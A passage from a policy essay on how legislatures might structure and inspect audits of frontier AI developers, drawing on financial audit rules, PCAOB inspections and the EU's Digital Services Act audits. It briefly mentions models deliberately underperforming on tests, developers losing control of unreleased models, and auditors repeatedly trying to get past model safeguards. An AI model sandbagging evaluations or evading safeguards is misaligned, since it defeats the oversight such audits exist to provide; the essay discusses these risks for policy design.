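Thousands of companies buy financial audits from a few firms, but the market for AI audits will have few buyers as well as few sellers. Suppose six developers have to buy audits, and three qualified auditors take two clients each at equal fees. Each client then supplies half of its auditor's audit income.

Accountants' ethics rules treat much lower figures as dangerous. Under the international code for accountants, an auditor that gets more than 15% of its fees from one public company for two years in a row must have another accountant review the audit before issuing its opinion. If this continues for five years, the auditor normally has to resign. British rules are stricter and generally make an auditor give up a listed client that regularly supplies more than 10% of its income. The SEC sets no fixed percentage.

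No auditor whose only income came from these six developers could meet either limit:

| Number of auditors | Clients each | Share of audit income from each client |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 1 | 6 | 17% |

Even a monopolist would be over 15%. The table also shows that adding auditors gives developers more choice but makes each auditor more dependent on its clients. In a market this small, a legislature cannot rely on competition to keep auditors honest.

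Income from elsewhere would help. If each audit cost $10 million, an auditor with two clients would need a total income of about $67 million to bring each client down to 15%:

$10 million ÷ 0.15 ≈ $67 million

About $47 million of this would have to come from other work or from donors. One of the Big Four could manage that easily, and a well-funded non-profit might too. METR recently raised $71 million. If it received that much in donations each year and did two such audits, each client would supply about 11% of its income. That share would be higher if METR needs to spread the $71 million over several years, as it may.

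A fixed 15% limit would therefore favour accounting firms and charities over new companies that specialise in AI audits, the companies a legislature would most like to attract. Requiring an outside review above the limit, as the international code does, would be better than banning the audit. The reviewer would often be one of the other two auditors, so the law would have to stop it from using the review to win the client.

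Suppose one of the three auditors closes, or the state bars it for misconduct. Two developers need a new auditor, and the two remaining auditors have to take on 50% more work. If one of the remaining auditors recently designed safeguards for one of those two developers, that developer has only one possible auditor, which can charge almost what it likes. A regulator that foresaw this would hesitate to bar anyone, as prosecutors hesitated to indict KPMG. The state could decide in advance who would take over a failed auditor's clients, and require the failed auditor to hand over its files and let its staff move.

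### Europe's compulsory audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest working example of all this. Every year, online platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must hire and pay an independent auditor to check whether they have met their duties under the act. Some duties are simple, such as giving users a point of contact. Others are as open-ended as those in AI safety, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections, children's welfare and fundamental rights.

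The EU's rules on auditors resemble those in Illinois but go further. An auditor's pay may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold related services to the platform in the previous year or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The detailed rules, reproduced by Lexaris, also require reasonable assurance, as in a financial audit.

The new audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) brought in few new kinds of auditors, though lawmakers might have hoped for more. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits, which platforms published in late 2024, as Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, and Holistic AI, a small company specialising in AI assessment, audited Wikipedia. Many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms, according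 to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

The auditors did report failures. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted the opinions on each separate obligation in the first two rounds. (KPMG is one of the main auditors, so it has an interest in how the system looks.)

| Opinion on each obligation | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
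|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Yet 19 of the 23 services in the second round received a negative opinion overall. The two results are compatible because one failed obligation is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. A platform with 50 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others, would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all:

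0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 4.5%

An overall DSA verdict that nearly every platform fails doesn't help readers tell a careless platform from a careful one. The Illinois test of "substantial" compliance has the opposite weakness, because a developer could fail one important duty and still get a favourable verdict. Separate opinions on each duty, which most DSA auditors now set out in a table, would be more useful to readers under either law.

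The fall in negative opinions is harder to interpret because the percentages in the table exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, including some of the most important ones. Platforms may still have fixed their faults. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff, describes the trend as a measurable improvement in compliance.

### What the platform auditors avoided

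In the first round of DSA audits, auditors declined to give an opinion on the systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was investigating those platforms. EY skipped 14 provisions in all for Facebook, according to Holznagel (2025), *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. EY reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this and points out that an investigation is a reason for more scrutiny. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

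EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to the same industry coalition, the European Contact Group, which issued guidance advising auditors to withhold many of these opinions. Because these firms together did 17 of 19 audits, they could make their own cautious reading of the law normal practice before the regulator had taken a position.

FTI ignored the guidance. Although the Commission was also investigating X, FTI examined X's systemic-risk duties and found that X had failed some of them. For example, X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected these risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the coalition. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG found that BDO's report gave no negative opinion on any single obligation,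 although its overall opinion was still negative because of the investigations.

X's change of auditor looks like the auditor-shopping that the auditee-pays model encourages, though X may have had other reasons to change. The wider record is more reassuring, since 17 of the 19 services kept their auditor even though every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained some negative conclusions. Pornhub also seems to have tolerated a critical auditor. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused in 2026 to verify the age of all its users, and that FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. Platforms may tolerate a negative finding about a late notification more easily than a finding that they mishandled risks to society, which only X received in the first round.

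Auditors were also reluctant to decide what the law meant. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so EY often checked Facebook against Facebook's own definitions. The act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook took this to mean at least seven violations in a year, which it punished with a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case in which EY challenged such a definition. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms on a rule about labelling influencers' advertising. The auditors passed all eight, although they interpreted the rule differently and checked it with varying rigour.

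Most worrying for AI, the accounting firms declined to vouch for the technology itself. In its report on YouTube, EY gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and the KPMG and Deloitte reports that Holznagel read contained similar statements. The firms had checked documents about the recommendation system, and in places the code, but not whether the system was safe. If an audit of an AI developer carried the same disclaimer, it would leave out most of what the public wants to know.

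Inexperience explains some of this. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of all 19 first-round reports, notes that financial auditors rely on methods developed over decades, while platforms did not report their figures in the same format. It also found that the audits exposed real discrepancies in the platforms' disclosures. Later rounds should improve as the Commission issues guidance. Its 2025 guidelines on protecting children have already given platforms and auditors firmer criteria to check against, and most companies compared themselves with the guidelines in their 2026 reports.

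There are no good figures on what the audits cost. The Commission charged the platforms €58.2 million for its own supervision in 2025, according to Euronews (2025), but this does not include what the platforms paid their auditors. CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies*, from a technology industry association that campaigns against such rules, estimates that complying with the whole act costs American companies $750 million a year, but that figure covers far more than audits. Illinois could avoid this lack of data by requiring developers to report what they pay for audits.

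OpenAI's main product, ChatGPT, will soon enter this system. In August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large search engine, with until January 2027 to meet the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore have to buy a yearly audit, although it will cover only ChatGPT's search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The audit won't examine whether OpenAI could lose control of an unreleased model, but it will give at least one auditor experience with a frontier developer's staff and records, possibly before the first Illinois audits. If OpenAI picks one of the Big Four, that firm will have an advantage over specialists when developers choose their Illinois auditors.

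### How many people can do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred specialists worldwide. If there are 300, and six developers each need a team of 15 for a year, the audits would occupy 90 of them, or 30%. If the FRONTIER Act also passed and four very large developers each needed a team of 30 for continuing assessment, that would occupy another 120, bringing the total to 70%. These specialists already test models before release, advise governments and invent the tests that everyone else uses. Some also could not audit a particular developer because they own its shares or recently worked there.

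The number of auditors also doesn't show which skills are in short supply. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else could check that part of the work. Financial auditors don't meet this standard when they audit an oil company. They don't employ someone for every job on a drilling rig, but bring in an expert to value the reserves and then check that expert's work. An AI audit probably needs deep expertise in model testing and security, and ordinary audit skills for much of the rest.

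The shortage of auditors for AI developers may be limited to certain skills. Accountants, lawyers and security auditors number in the hundreds of thousands, and many of them could check whether a manager signed off on a model before its launch, but very few could tell whether a model had deliberately done badly on a test.

### Widening the supply without lowering the standard

A consortium could combine these skills. An accounting firm might review governance and records, a security company might test the protection of the model weights, and an evaluator might test the models. The EU's rules for DSA audits allow such groups, and the Illinois act's test of competence already counts the auditor's contractors. But a legislature that counted consortia could overestimate developers' choice of auditors, because several consortia might rely on the same evaluator for model tests.

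Someone also has to settle disagreements within the group. An accounting firm that depended on the developer's fee could overrule a small subcontractor, as Andersen's Enron partner overruled the firm's own experts. The specialists should therefore sign their own part of the report, and the lead auditor should have no power to edit it. The limits on ties to the developer would also have to cover every member and subcontractor. Otherwise, a consortium could use a subcontractor with a conflict of interest that its lead firm is not allowed to have.

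Shared audits, as proposed in Britain, would train newcomers more gradually. An established auditor would remain responsible for the whole audit while a new one took a defined part, such as checking the dates of safety tests. In its first year, the new auditor would learn how a frontier developer works without having to judge the developer's most dangerous model. Britain never put the idea into law, so nobody knows how well it would work there. Sharing an audit would also add to the developer's costs, because the two auditors would have to coordinate.

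Governments could do the most specialised work themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American audit systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear security and finance. Public bodies tended to be more involved where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where the information was sensitive and where checking it was expensive. All three conditions apply to tests that need deep access to a frontier model, so the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct role in those tests and that governance and security audits be left mostly to private firms under public oversight. Its rough first estimate is that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. The paper describes what existing systems do but does not measure whether they work.

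A government test team would take over the work that private auditors have the fewest people to do, and it could use one set of tests for every developer. But it would have to recruit from the same few hundred people. If the American government hired 100 evaluators from METR, Apollo and similar organisations, it would weaken several existing auditors to create a new one. Public money increases the supply of evaluators only when it trains people or attracts them from elsewhere, including from the developers.

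The timing of audits is the easiest thing to change. All the largest developers in Illinois will come under the audit duty on 1 January 2028. If each audit takes 15 people four months, six developers audited at the same time would need 90 auditors. If the state spread the audits over the year in three groups of two, the same 30 people could do them all. They would need strict confidentiality rules because they would move between competitors, but the state would not have to wait for more auditors to be trained.

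Lawmakers could also phase in deeper audits, starting with compliance audits, which draw more on ordinary audit skills, and adding adequacy assessments when enough people can do them. The FRONTIER Act would instead introduce both together for very large developers. A compliance audit alone can miss a dangerously weak safeguard, so a phased law should make model testing by a public body available from the start.

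Rapid growth can also leave a field short of experienced auditors. If the field doubled from 300 people to 600 in a year while a fifth of the original staff left, 360 people, or 60%, would have less than a year's experience. Each experienced auditor would have to supervise one or two beginners while doing more audits than before. The British challengers grew more slowly, had a mature set of standards to follow, and still did poorly in inspections. An inexperienced AI auditor is also likely to fall back on what it can check with confidence, such as whether a document exists, as the accounting firms did with online platforms.

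A state that finds too few good auditors in 2028 would do better to narrow the first audits than to accept weak ones. An auditor could thoroughly examine internal use and the security of model weights, and state that it had not examined the rest. The EU's code makes an exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, which gives them a reason not to search very hard. Illinois could allow a postponement only when a public official, not the developer, had confirmed the shortage, and could require the developer to publish which parts of its safety work nobody had audited that year.

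## Inspecting the auditors

The first AI auditors will be few and mostly inexperienced, so a legislature needs a way to find out whether their work is any good. Financial auditors reviewed one another's work until 2002. Since then, PCAOB inspectors have reviewed a selection of finished audits every year.

### When accountants reviewed one another

From 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's own association, ran a peer review programme for firms that audited public companies. Every three years each firm had another accounting firm examine a sample of its audits and its system of quality control, the rules and checks meant to keep its audits up to standard. The reviewer then issued a public opinion on that system.

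The largest firms reviewed one another, and none failed a review in 25 years. A firm that was harsh on a rival could expect the same treatment. Deloitte's review of Andersen in late 2001, which left out the Enron audit, ended in a favourable opinion. The Public Oversight Board oversaw the programme, but the profession funded the board. In 2000 the board planned special reviews of whether firms were obeying the independence rules, and the profession's association refused to pay for them.

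Peer review had some value. *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that audit firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after bad ones. But we can infer little from this about the largest firms, which never got a bad review.

### What a PCAOB inspection involves

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit an American public company, even if the firm is based abroad. Registration gives the board the right to inspect the firm, fine it and, in serious cases, expel it. The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies and every three years otherwise, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Six firms currently get yearly inspections. The PCAOB had more than 500 inspectors when it set its 2026 budget, and they inspected 220 to 230 firms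 a year.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains how inspectors chose the 64 KPMG audits they reviewed. They picked 48 mainly because the accounts seemed more likely to be wrong, and 12 at random so that no audit team could be sure of avoiding inspection. A separate team of inspectors picked the other four to examine current concerns, such as audit work that KPMG had sent to offshore service centres.

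Inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the hardest or riskiest part. They have the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures, but no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can therefore see when an auditor didn't test a control, but often can't tell whether the control worked.

They sort what they find into four parts of the inspection report:

- Part I.A lists audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. Published deficiency rates count only these audits.
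- Part I.B lists other broken rules, such as failing to keep documents or to tell the audit committee something it should know.
- Part I.C lists apparent breaches of the independence rules.
- Part II criticises the firm's system of quality control.

The PCAOB publishes its findings on individual audits without naming the companies. One of KPMG's deficient audits appears as "Issuer A – Industrials", so that company's investors cannot learn from the report that its audit was weak. Criticisms of an audit firm's quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to satisfy the board within 12 months. In March 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published more of an earlier report because a firm had missed that deadline.

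The threat of publication gives a firm good reason to fix its procedures, but a firm that fixes them never has to tell the public what was wrong. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman 2010) found that clients did not react to PCAOB reports as they had to peer reviews, probably because peer reviewers published an overall opinion on a firm's quality control and the PCAOB does not. In this respect, the public learned less after Congress replaced friendly peer reviewers with an independent inspector.

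### Deficiency rates and what they measure

The largest firms' deficiency rates have fallen quickly, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
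| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms the board inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, so part of its recent fall reversed an earlier rise.

The 39% is the share of inspected audits that were deficient, not the share of companies that published false accounts. It also can't be taken as the rate for all audits, because inspectors pick many audits for risk. From 2023 to 2025, they found deficiencies in 31 of the 139 KPMG audits picked for risk (22%) and in five of the 47 picked at random or for the separate team (11%). The second group is small, but its rate is probably closer to the rate for all KPMG audits.

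A deficient audit can also approve accurate accounts. An auditor who never checks the stock in a warehouse has done a bad audit even if all the stock is there. Inspectors reviewed 312 audits at the six largest firms in 2025 and found 39 deficient. Only one review led a company to restate its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. The center represents audit firms and has an interest in making this point. More of the accounts may also have contained errors, since inspectors could not check the companies' books.

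The same confusion would arise with AI. An inspector might find that an auditor had hardly tested a developer's monitoring system, without learning whether the system worked. Newspapers would probably report this as a finding that the developer was unsafe. The inspector should report separately how many audits lacked evidence and how many reached a conclusion that turned out to be wrong.

### Whether inspections improve audits

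Falling deficiency rates are weak evidence that inspections work, because auditors may simply have learned what inspectors look for. Some researchers have found better tests.

Companies listed in the United States often have foreign auditors, and some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. Auditors who were open to inspection gave going-concern warnings and reported serious control weaknesses more often, and they let their clients adjust earnings less. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. Governments decided who was open to inspection, so the result is unlikely to reflect good auditors volunteering, though the countries may have differed in other ways. The comparison was based on whether the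 PCAOB could inspect an auditor, so some of the benefit may have come from knowing that an inspector might arrive.

China was the most important country to refuse inspections. It did not let inspectors in until 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The inspectors found deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong.

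DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, compared firms and years in which inspectors had found many faults with those in which they had found few. After a bad inspection of its work on internal controls, a firm gave unfavourable opinions on clients' controls more often. It gave more of these opinions to companies whose accounts were wrong at the time, which suggests that it had become better at finding problems and was not just trying to look tough. Audit fees also rose, presumably because the firm was doing more work.

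*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) tested whether inspecting auditors made investors trust companies' accounts more. If it did, a company's share price should move more when it reports surprising earnings. Inspections began at different times for different auditors, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors were already subject to inspection with companies whose auditors were not yet. Share prices did respond more strongly once oversight had begun. This measures investors' confidence rather than the accuracy of the accounts, but investors have a reason to judge accuracy carefully because they lose money when their confidence is misplaced.

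These studies have different weaknesses but agree with one another, so the case for inspection is stronger than the case for banning consulting or rotating audit firms. Inspection should also help with AI audits, because it punishes an auditor for skipping work even if nothing goes wrong at the client. The effect on investors has no obvious equivalent for AI audits, because no market price moves when a developer publishes a safety report.

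### Stolen lists and slow cases

An inspection is much less useful if the auditor knows which audits the inspector will review. In 2015, after doing badly in several inspections, KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, and he brought confidential inspection plans with him. Over the next two years, two other PCAOB employees passed KPMG more information, and at least one was hoping for a job there. Senior KPMG staff used this information to go back over the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived.

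The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner reported the leak. KPMG told the authorities and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, which also covered staff cheating on internal training exams.

The inspectors had not noticed that KPMG was preparing for them. Staff at an agency that inspects AI auditors would face a greater temptation, because auditors and developers would both want to hire them and could pay them far more. The law should make inspectors wait before joining a firm they have inspected, and few of them should know in advance what the next inspection will cover.

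The PCAOB also has to bring a separate disciplinary case to punish anyone for a deficient audit, because the finding itself carries no fine. The Project On Government Oversight counted 808 deficient Big Four audits in the board's reports up to 2019, but only 18 cases against those firms or their staff.

The board became much stricter under Erica Williams, who chaired it from January 2022 to July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 134 completed cases over audits in that time and $83.0 million in penalties. That was 76% of all the penalties the board had imposed in such cases in 23 years, which leaves very little for everyone else who had led it:

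($83.0 million ÷ 0.76) − $83.0 million ≈ $26 million

Contested cases can take years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act generally keeps them secret until they end, and an appeal to the SEC normally suspends the punishment. One small firm, Gately & Associates, issued 29 more audit reports while its case was pending, and investors in the companies it audited could not have known about the charges.

Keeping charges secret protects an innocent auditor from losing clients over a false accusation, and a specialist AI auditor with two clients would need that protection more than KPMG does. But a developer might rely on a careless auditor for several more years while the charges are secret. An AI law could compromise by making charges public once an independent judge has found enough evidence for a hearing.

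### Who controls the inspector

The PCAOB is a private non-profit body, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Congress let it charge a levy so that its funding would not depend on a yearly vote. For 2026, public companies owe $280.3 million and broker-dealers, firms that trade securities, owe $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*.

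Funding the board through a levy has not protected it from politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision because its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill, not because senators had voted to keep the board.

The SEC made large changes without any new law. It approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the board, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%, as CFO Dive reported. The board also planned to shrink its workforce, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* criticises the budget as business as usual and argues for even fewer inspectors. In early 2026 the SEC installed new board members and a new chair,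 Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members*, 2026). In November the board approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026). That would be about an eighth less than in 2025.

The SEC replaced the PCAOB's whole board under President Trump in 2017 and 2018, and removed its chair under President Biden in 2021. Fixed terms would not have prevented these dismissals, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) that the SEC must be free to dismiss the board's members. The leaders of a federal inspector of AI auditors built on the same model would be just as easy to dismiss.

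The board also plans to change how it inspects firms. PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) would concentrate inspections on firms' systems of quality control and use reviews of individual audits as a supplement. The final plan, which the board approved in November, also includes an overhaul of inspections. A reasonable argument for the change is that one fault in a firm's system can damage thousands of audits, while inspectors read only 64.

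However, the law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems in time. The public could learn even less than it does now unless the board finds another way to report. Peer reviewers also gave opinions on quality control, and the largest firms always passed. Good procedures are weak evidence of a good audit, as Andersen's manual showed at Waste Management. The board has proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

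### Whether the 2025 results are real

The change of leadership makes it harder to believe the fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8%. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds of so large a fall by luck at 1 in 14,000. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The board published a staff study of a smaller improvement the year before, but it offered no explanation for this one.

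The report dates are odd too. All four reports on the 2024 inspections carried the same date in February 2025, while the next set was dated from 21 May to 22 July 2026. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. The post's author suspects that some firms got findings removed, most likely by the board, but admits that this is speculation.

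The fall in rates could have innocent explanations. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Botic, the board's acting chair before Logothetis, told Thomson Reuters that inspectors had already done enough work to expect lower rates. BDO's and Grant Thornton's rates also fell a lot, which is evidence against special favour to the Big Four, although more lenient inspections of all firms would produce the same pattern. The odds of 1 in 14,000 rule out luck, but the inspectors may have changed which audits they chose.

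Some real improvement seems likely, but outsiders cannot tell how much, because the law keeps the drafts and the challenges confidential. An AI law could easily prevent this kind of doubt by requiring the inspector to publish how many draft findings it dropped, who asked for them to be dropped and why, with sensitive details removed.

### Who would inspect AI auditors

Illinois has created no body to inspect AI auditors and no register from which it could remove a bad one. State officials receive the same redacted audit reports as the public, so they cannot easily compare an auditor's conclusions with the evidence. If an auditor did almost no work and wrote a confident report, the state would probably find out only if it investigated the developer for some other reason.

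California's AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop. With a register, a state knows who is working as an auditor and can revoke their registration. But PCAOB registration matters mainly because inspections follow it. A state that relies on complaints will receive few about lenient audits, because usually only the auditor and the developer know an audit was lenient, and both benefit from it. The agency that will regulate California's IVOs still has time to write inspections into its rules.

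The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department stronger powers over IVOs, the assessors in the Act's upper tier. An applicant for a licence would have to submit a plan covering its tests, methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications. The department would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate.

The department would have to revoke the licence if it found any of these things:

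- The plan was materially misleading, or the IVO had seriously departed from it.
- The IVO had lost its independence or failed to meet its other duties under the act.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- Models it had verified were not acceptably safe. An IVO could escape this if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had failed to carry it out.

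The rule on unsafe models is stricter than financial auditing, where a firm does not automatically lose its registration because a client's accounts are false. It gives the IVO a strong reason to put every serious weakness in writing. But it may be too severe to use, because officials could avoid making the finding to keep from losing one of only a few IVOs. The department should also write lighter penalties into its regulations, such as a year without new clients.

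The bill would let the department order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The IVO and the developer would both have to keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for five years, and show them to the department on request. An inspector would need these powers, but the bill does not set a schedule of inspections, and a busy or reluctant department might never use them. The only fee in the bill's registration rules would cover the cost of registering developers, so the money for inspecting IVOs would have to come from elsewhere.

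The bill would not require a licence for the auditors who do its yearly compliance audits. The developer would have to keep an unredacted copy of the report, but the bill does not tell the auditor to keep its evidence. Like the Illinois act, it also lets the developer restrict the auditor's notes and copies, so an inspector might find no audit file to review.

Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They hope a private body could keep up with the industry better than a government agency. They may be right, but the events of 2025 and 2026 show that a private body is still exposed to political pressure if officials choose its leaders and approve its budget.

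*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent board to keep audit methods up to date, because a fixed standard would soon be obsolete and several competing standards could do more harm than good. Inspections would still be needed to catch careless auditors. Without standards, though, an inspector could offer only its own opinion of what the auditor should have done, and the auditor would dispute it. The PCAOB both writes the standards and inspects against them, so it can use its inspectors' findings to improve the standards. One body should do both jobs for AI too, especially as there are too few experts to staff two.

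The small number of AI audits would make inspection easier in some ways. The PCAOB has to sample, but an AI inspector could examine every audit. Suppose six developers each bought a $10 million audit and inspection took a fifth as much work:

20% × 6 × $10 million = $12 million

A levy of $2 million per developer would pay for the inspector. If each audit needed 15 people, the inspector would need about 18. With only six developers, hiding their names would be pointless, so the inspector could publicly identify the weak audits.

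### Re-checking an audit after the model has changed

PCAOB inspectors can review an audit file a year after the audit because the ledger for the audited year stays the same. By then, an AI developer may have retrained its model several times and replaced the safeguards around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

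An inspector therefore has to judge whether the auditor's conclusion was justified when it was made, separately from whether it still holds. An auditor who did good work in March is not to blame if the conclusion no longer holds because the developer retrained the model in June. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day rule for further reports from IVOs deals with such later changes.

Much of the evidence for that does not go out of date. Usage logs, test transcripts, records of computing power and meeting minutes will look the same a year later if somebody keeps them. The inspector can check that the auditor collected them, followed up anything suspicious and reached a conclusion that the evidence supports.

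Running the tests again is harder. The inspector would need a frozen copy of the model and everything else that affected the results, including its instructions, filters, tools and settings. The developer could store this copy on its own secure computers. The auditor would record the copy's hash, a short code that is calculated from the files and changes if anyone alters them. The inspector could then recalculate the hash to confirm that it had the right model. The FRONTIER Act's five-year rule covers materials that support the report but does not mention the model, so the regulations should mention it.

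Even an exact copy of the model can give different answers, because a model's output is usually partly random. Suppose the auditor tried 500 times to get past a safeguard and succeeded 10 times, or 2%. The inspector repeats the test and succeeds 20 times, or 4%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between 5% and 10% of the time, even though the second rate is double the first. Chance would not explain the gap if the inspector succeeded 60 times, or 12%.

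The inspector might also succeed more often because it knew a trick discovered after the auditor's tests. That would be a reason to warn the developer and update the standards, but not to punish the auditor. The inspector should repeat the auditor's tests first and then try newer ones.

Some of what auditors observe cannot be replayed later, such as how the security team responded to a simulated break-in or whether an engineer seemed afraid to answer a question. An inspector would have to watch that part of the audit or visit the site within days, as the technicians did in Gujarat. The inspector could turn up unannounced at one or two audits in progress each year. The auditors would not know which ones, so they would have to be careful in all of them.

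## Making a bad audit costly for the auditor

An inspector can show that an audit was careless, but the finding alone does the audit firm little harm. Fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation is supposed to give auditors a stronger reason to be careful. These threats work only if someone notices the bad audit and the auditor has enough to lose, and either condition may not hold in AI.

### Suing an auditor in the United States

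American investors can sue an auditor over false accounts, but what they must prove depends on how they bought their shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought newly registered shares can sue the auditor who certified the accounts in the registration documents. They don't have to prove bad intent, and the auditor avoids liability only by showing that it investigated reasonably. People who bought their shares from other investors usually have to sue for fraud under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that carelessness does not amount to fraud, so these investors must show that the auditor knew the accounts were false, though most courts also accept proof that it was reckless.

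Auditors became harder to sue in the 1990s. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that private investors could not sue someone merely for helping another person commit securities fraud. Investors can still hold an auditor liable for its own false opinion, but usually not for helping a client arrange a misleading deal.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 then made fraud suits harder to start. Investors must state specific facts that strongly suggest intent, generally before they can demand to see the auditor's files. An auditor that did not knowingly break the law generally pays only for its share of the blame. An auditor found 10% responsible for a $1 billion investor loss would owe about $100 million. Before the act, it could have owed the whole $1 billion if the company had gone bankrupt.

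Auditors still sometimes pay large sums. PwC audited the parent of Colonial Bank, an Alabama lender that collapsed in 2009 after a mortgage company defrauded it for years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the government agency that took over the failed bank, sued PwC for negligence. In 2018 a judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million, and in 2019 the two sides settled for $335 million, less than 1% of PwC's worldwide revenue that year.

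Regulators can also suspend an audit firm. In 2024 China barred PwC's Chinese unit from auditing for six months over its work for the failed property developer Evergrande, according to Compliance Week.

### Whether investors punish a disgraced auditor's clients

An auditor's reputation is worth paying for if investors trust accounts more because that auditor approved them. If they do, damage to that reputation should lower the share prices of the auditor's other clients.

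Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, tested this with Arthur Andersen, which admitted on 10 January 2002 that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Over the next three days, the shares of Andersen's other clients did significantly worse than expected, and those of clients audited by its Houston office did worse still. The average loss was about $37.1 million across 284 clients:

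$37.115 million × 284 ≈ $10.5 billion

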